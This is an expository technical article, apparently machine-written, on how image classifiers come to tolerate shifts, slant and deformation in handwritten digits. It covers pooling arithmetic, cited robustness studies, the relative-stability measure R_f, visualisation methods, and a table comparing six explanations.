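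Suppose a vertical stroke crosses a row of eight pixels and gives the values $(0,0,0,1,1,0,0,0)$. A filter detects the stroke's left edge by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and replacing negative results with zero. Its responses are $(0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0)$. If a new writer puts the stroke one pixel further right, the responses become $(0,0,0,1,0,0,0,0)$. The filter applies the same weights at every position, so the response moves exactly as far as the stroke does, which is called equivariance, as distinct from invariance.

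Max pooling then replaces each pair of neighbouring responses with the larger one. Both rows now give $(0,1,0,0)$, so later layers can't distinguish the two writers. But if a third writer puts the stroke one pixel to the left of the first writer's, the response falls into a different pair and pooling gives $(1,0,0,0)$. Pooling in pairs removes the effect of only half of all one-pixel shifts. A second round would give $(1,0)$ for all three writers, but each round also discards information about where strokes are, some of which a network needs to detect the small gap at the top of a 4.

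If this mechanism explains how a digit classifier copes with new writers, most of the tolerance should exist before training. Visualisations of an output unit that start from different images should show the same strokes in slightly different positions, with nearly equal activations. The strokes would become clearer during training, but the range of positions would stay about the same.

Convolutional networks are less tolerant of shifts than their design suggests. When Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel, the network's top answer changed for 6% of ordinary crops in one pretrained version of ResNet-50 and 14% in another. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, it changed for 20% and 29%. They used the same shift for every photograph rather than searching for a damaging one.

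Newer networks are less sensitive to small shifts but still affected by them. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the edges of a crop by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly. A random shift changed the class predicted by ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, for about 2% of photographs, and the worst one-pixel shift did so for about 6%. Shifts can evidently change a network's internal features a good deal without changing the predicted class. They also used each network's features to match a photograph to the most similar of 1,300 others in its class. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the worst shift changed the match in 38% of cases but the predicted class in only about 7%.

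Much of the sensitivity comes from subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some positions, such as one per pair. Suppose a filter's responses to a stroke are $(0,0,1,1,0,0,0,0)$. Max pooling over pairs gives $(0,1,0,0)$, with an average of 0.25. After a one-pixel shift, the two responses of 1 fall into different pairs, so pooling gives $(0,1,1,0)$, with an average of 0.5. After a two-pixel shift, the average is 0.25 again. So the shift affects even a network that averages over all positions before it classifies the image.

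Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on MNIST in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*. In a simple network with pooling windows two, three or four pixels wide, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the window's width and fell in between. On enlarged digits, the ordinary VGG-16, whose last layers have separate weights for each position, lost almost all of its accuracy at the worst displacements. A version that averages each channel over the whole image after every pooling layer lost at most about 4 percentage points on images 128 pixels wide. Convolution can't give a network much tolerance to shifts if the layers after it treat every position separately, as the last layers of LeNet-5 do.

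Blurring the responses before subsampling helps, but the next layer can undo the benefit. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single bright pixel in a row of seven becomes $(0,4,4,0)$ after blurring and subsampling. If the pixel starts one place further left, the result is $(1,6,1,0)$. Both rows add up to 8, so their averages are the same despite the shift. But if the next unit lets through only values above 5, the first row produces no response, while the second still does.

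Other changes to the architecture can also make a network less sensitive to shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained a CIFAR-10 network without any subsampling. It was about as accurate as an ordinary one, at roughly 80%, and shifts didn't affect it. This approach takes too much computation for large photographs but would be practical for MNIST. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns a vision transformer to avoid sampling errors, and its network withstood realistic shifts better than the other transformers in the comparison.

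MNIST digits are already centred, so tolerance to shifts of the whole image hardly matters. Writers differ more in slant and proportion, and slant is a series of small sideways shifts, one for each row. Azulay and Weiss also prove that averaging can absorb separate shifts of different parts of an image, as long as the responses are smooth enough and everything that affects a feature moves together. If a stem 20 pixels tall leans by 5 degrees, its ends move by 0.9 pixels each, and pooling can absorb part of that. At 20 degrees, they move by 3.6 pixels, which is more than one or two rounds of pooling in pairs can reliably absorb.

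### Tolerance learned from many writers

Training on varied handwriting penalises a network for reacting to differences that don't change the label. Suppose a linear unit has the response $a$ to an upright 4, and leaning the digit slightly right or left changes the response by $+t$ or $-t$. If both leaning digits are in the training set with the target $y$, their average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a+t-y)^2 + (a-t-y)^2\big] = (a-y)^2 + t^2$$

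The term $t^2$ penalises sensitivity to slant, and gradient descent can keep reducing it after the response to the upright 4 is right. The leaning digits may come from real writers or from distorting other training digits, which is called data augmentation. In both cases, the penalty covers only the kinds of distortion in the training set.

If this explanation is right, a unit's best image might hardly change late in training, even as the unit comes to respond almost as strongly to a wider range of slants. A series of best images would then make the unit appear to have finished learning while its tolerance was still growing.

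Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured this kind of tolerance. They deformed test images smoothly, moving points by about one pixel, and compared the effect on the network's output $f$ with the effect of random noise:

$$R_f = \frac{\langle \|f(\tau x) - f(x)\|^2 \rangle}{\langle \|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|^2 \rangle}$$

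Here $\tau x$ is the deformed image, $\eta$ is noise that changes the pixels by the same total amount as a typical deformation, and the angle brackets stand for the median over many images and disturbances. The network is equally sensitive to deformation and noise when $R_f = 1$, and much less sensitive to deformation when $R_f$ is near 0.

Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1, even in convolutional networks. This counts against built-in tolerance, at least for small smooth deformations. After training, a ResNet and an EfficientNet (another convolutional design) generally had values between 0.01 and 0.1 on four datasets, one of which was MNIST. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was approximately

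$$\epsilon_t \approx 0.2\sqrt{R_f}$$

A network with $R_f = 0.01$ would have an error of about 2%, and one with $R_f = 0.09$ about 6%. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between error and $R_f$ was 0.97 for CIFAR-10 but 0.75 for MNIST, so $R_f$ predicts error less reliably for networks that read handwritten digits.

$R_f$ fell below its starting level only when networks were trained on roughly 1,000 or more CIFAR-10 photographs, and it kept falling as the training set grew. In trained networks, $R_f$ also fell from layer to layer. Both results are consistent with networks gradually learning tolerance from examples.

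Petrini and colleagues also tested distortion training on MNIST, using ResNet-18 networks trained on the original digits, on digits shifted by up to four pixels, or on smoothly deformed digits. Training on deformed digits made the networks only slightly more tolerant of deformation. ResNet-18 seems to have learned most of its tolerance from the natural variety in the training set. A method that can't learn tolerance has more to gain from distorted copies, as the window-matching classifier of Setterqvist and colleagues did from shifted ones.

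Learned tolerance may not extend to unusual images. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical photographs, but did for nearly 30% of the least typical ones. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes and positions used in training. A digit reader could similarly tolerate slant in ordinary 4s but not in oddly written ones, where tolerance would be most useful.

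The five-photograph test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* shows where in a network tolerance appears. Small shifts, rotations and changes of size affected the first layer's activations dramatically but the seventh layer's much less. The output generally stayed stable under shifts and changes of size but not under rotation, unless the object had rotational symmetry. The network was trained on different crops of each photograph, so its tolerance to shifts could come from convolution, the crops or both. Its tolerance to size is easier to attribute to learning, because convolution doesn't provide it and photographs show objects at many sizes.

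Another way to look for learned tolerance is to track how the activations for different digits separate during training. In *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, Shine, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST for up to 100,000 epochs. They plotted each image's activations as a point along the three directions in which the activations varied most. The clouds of points for different digits overlapped heavily at first, spread out in a middle period, and then moved apart.

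If the network were learning to ignore style, the 4s of different writers should also move closer together. The study is ambiguous about whether they do. Its text describes the clouds contracting late in training, but one caption links the highest accuracy to greater distances both within and between digits. Accuracy had levelled off after about 100 epochs, so a later contraction couldn't explain much of the improvement. The plots show training digits, so repeating them with digits from new writers would be a better test.

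A more serious difficulty is that simple digit readers never reach a low $R_f$. Petrini and colleagues tested a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, much like the small digit reader from the first section, and its $R_f$ started near 1 and rose during training. LeNet's $R_f$ also stayed above 1 on MNIST. Such networks still read most new handwriting correctly, so the task doesn't require them to be especially stable to deformation relative to noise.

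The networks could still be quite tolerant of deformation, because $R_f$ is their sensitivity to deformation divided by their sensitivity to noise. Suppose deformation changes a network's output by 2% of the typical difference between two test images (in squared distance). If noise changes it by 1%, $R_f$ is 2. If noise changes it by 20%, $R_f$ is 0.1, although the tolerance to deformation is the same. On MNIST, sensitivity to deformation alone correlated with test error almost as well as the ratio did (0.71 compared with 0.75). For a network that reads digits, both parts of the ratio are worth reporting.

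### Cues that happen to suffice

A network doesn't have to learn tolerance for details that never affect its output. If a few simple measurements distinguish the digits in a dataset, the network can use those and ignore much of each digit's shape. It then classifies new writers' digits correctly as long as the same measurements still distinguish them.

MNIST centres each digit by its centre of mass, which provides one such measurement. If a 1 is drawn as a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, its foot ends up 9.5 pixels below the middle. Widening the top row to ten pixels makes a 7 and raises the centre of mass, so centring moves the whole digit down and the foot ends up about 12.4 pixels below the middle. Ink near the bottom edge is therefore evidence against a 1, regardless of the strokes' shape.

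One small fully connected digit reader appears to have used this cue. Two hidden units that counted against the digit 1 responded strongly to the foot of a 7. Most of the network's other hidden units also seemed to rule digits out. For example, a unit that counted against 3 responded to the tail of a 2 where it reached far to the right. A 3 has most of its ink near its right edge, so centring moves it left and keeps the far right clear. These observations come from an informal look at one network, but that network is a real counterpart to the imagined edge network.

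If this explanation is right, pictures of output units should have ink in a few informative places and look little like digits. Cues that rule a digit out are particularly easy to miss. For example, if ink along the bottom edge counts against a 1, an image that maximises the logit for 1 would be black there. But it would also be black there if those pixels had no effect and the optimisation started from a black image. Minimising the logit would reveal the cue by putting ink along the bottom edge.

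Shine and colleagues offer some evidence that digit networks find simple cues early. For each pixel, they calculated how much knowing whether it contained ink reduced the uncertainty about the digit. The first-layer weights that changed most in the early period belonged to the most informative pixels, with a correlation of 0.965. The correlation fell to 0.874 in the middle period and 0.855 in the late one. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, however, because pixels that are always black carry no information and training usually leaves their weights almost unchanged. Repeating the calculation with only the pixels that often contain ink would be more informative.

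Changing the images gives more direct evidence. Yadav and Bottou found that a half-pixel difference in centring between training and test digits clearly lowered accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues used their planted pixel to show how readily a network learns to use an artificial cue. VGG-16's failures on off-centre digits also show that it depended on position, but they don't prove that it ignored shape, because a network that detects strokes only at fixed positions would fail on the same images.

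To separate these possibilities, a researcher could erase the lowest three pixels of a 7's stem, which would still leave an obvious 7. For comparison, they would erase three pixels from the middle of the stem instead. If the first change raises the logit for 1 much more than the second, the network relies on how far the foot reaches.

Such crude cues might together account for 99% accuracy, even if each one is weak. If ten independent cues each favour the right digit over a rival by 2 to 1, together they favour it by $2^{10}$ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Real cues overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The informal example comes from a small network without convolution, which may have been largely limited to such cues. How much a more accurate convolutional network depends on them is an open question that high accuracy on centred test digits can't settle.

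### Showing what a unit tolerates

A single best image can't show how tolerant a unit is. For a 4 slanted by $s$ degrees, one unit might have an activation of $10 - 0.01s^2$ and another $10 - 0.1s^2$. Both respond most to the same upright 4, with an activation of 10. At a slant of 10 degrees, the first unit's activation falls to 9 and the second's to 0.

Measuring how sharply the response curves downwards around its peak would distinguish these two units. Zeiler and Fergus object that invariances in higher layers are too complex for such a local description. For example, the curvature around a plain 7 doesn't show whether the unit also responds to a 7 with a crossbar. Facets can show that, but they don't show how the unit responds between them, and two facets that look alike don't show how much either can change before the response drops.

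**Transforming real digits** fills some of these gaps. A researcher could take 100 test 4s, shear each from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, and record how far the logit for 4 exceeds the next highest logit. Repeating this with the same digits at every checkpoint would show whether the tolerated range widens during training. Some of the digits should be unusual, given how much typicality mattered in Azulay and Weiss's experiments. The method can only find tolerance to changes the researcher thinks to test.

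**Searching for tolerated changes** avoids that restriction. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It starts with a reference image $x^*$ that strongly activates a unit, then looks for an image $x$ that is as different as possible but has nearly the same activation:

$$\text{maximise } \|f_k(x) - f_k(x^*)\| \quad \text{and minimise } |a(x) - a(x^*)|$$

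Here $a$ is the unit's activation and $f_k$ is the list of activations in an earlier layer $k$, or the pixels themselves. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the 4,096 inputs of an image generator and favours candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on both goals. Suppose three candidates have distances of 5, 8 and 6 from the reference and change the activation by 1, 3 and 4. The second candidate beats the third on both goals because it is farther from the reference and changes the activation less. The first and second both remain, because the second is farther from the reference but the first changes the activation less.

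The changes that a linear unit tolerates are easy to find. With the weights $(4,-2,2,-1)$ from the earlier examples, changing the image from $(1,0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1,0)$ turns two of the four pixels from black to white but leaves the activation at 4.

Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When they maximised pixel distance from the reference image, the resulting images were further from it than two typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. Activation fell by 34% on average, but extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size reduced it more while changing the pixels less.

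The choice of layer determined what changed. Maximising the distance in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and in a late layer it altered pose or the number of objects. A trained classifier could identify fairly reliably which layer the search had used.

Twenty-five people also sorted such images into 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard ResNet-50. As the search moved to later layers, recognition got worse for the adversarially trained network but better for the standard one. People recognised the best images from the adversarially trained network about as well as photographs, so those images alone would have suggested that adversarial training had largely aligned the network with human vision.

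The published tests used photographs, but the method would also suit a digit classifier. At each checkpoint, a researcher could start from the same real 4 and find the image that differs most from it while keeping 90% of the margin between the logit for 4 and the next-highest logit. If people still see 4s in these images at the end of training, the network tolerates differences in style. If they see other digits or meaningless marks, it ignores details that matter to human readers.

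A generator trained on handwriting complicates this test, because it would tend to produce digits even if the unit responded to something else. Without a generator, the search could add speckle that has no effect on the unit. Limiting the search to blurred or coarse pixel changes would be a reasonable compromise.

### Six explanations compared

The table lists what each explanation predicts. These predictions are inferred from the mechanisms, and one network may combine several mechanisms. Each experiment compares an explanation with the one hardest to distinguish from it.

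| Explanation | Picture early in training | Picture late in training | Experiment against the nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template per digit | A blurred average digit | The same single peak from every start, with more speckle | *Against stored styles:* add a stroke on the left, on the right, on both sides and on neither. For a template, the first two logits must add up to the same total as the last two. |
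| Stored styles | Common styles, as whole digits | Rare styles as additional whole-digit facets | *Against shared parts:* withhold 7s that have both a crossbar and a tick. Stored styles predict many extra errors on them. |
| Shared parts | Strokes in hidden units while output pictures are still blurred | Output facets that differ in only one part | *Against ignored detail:* break the joins between strokes without changing how far the ink reaches. Shared parts predict a larger fall in accuracy. |
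| Built-in tolerance | Unclear patterns that already work in several nearby positions | Clear strokes with about the same range of positions | *Against learned tolerance:* compare the effects of small shifts and equally large noise before and after training. Built-in tolerance predicts little change in their ratio. |
| Learned tolerance | A best image that works only over a narrow range of slants | A similar best image that works over a wide range | *Against built-in tolerance:* train only on upright digits and test on slanted ones. Learned tolerance predicts many more errors than after training on varied slants. |
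| Ignored detail | Ink or gaps in a few telling places | Much the same marks, with most of the shape free to change | *Against learned tolerance:* find very different images that leave the logit's lead nearly intact, and ask people to name them. Ignored detail predicts that many no longer look like the digit. |
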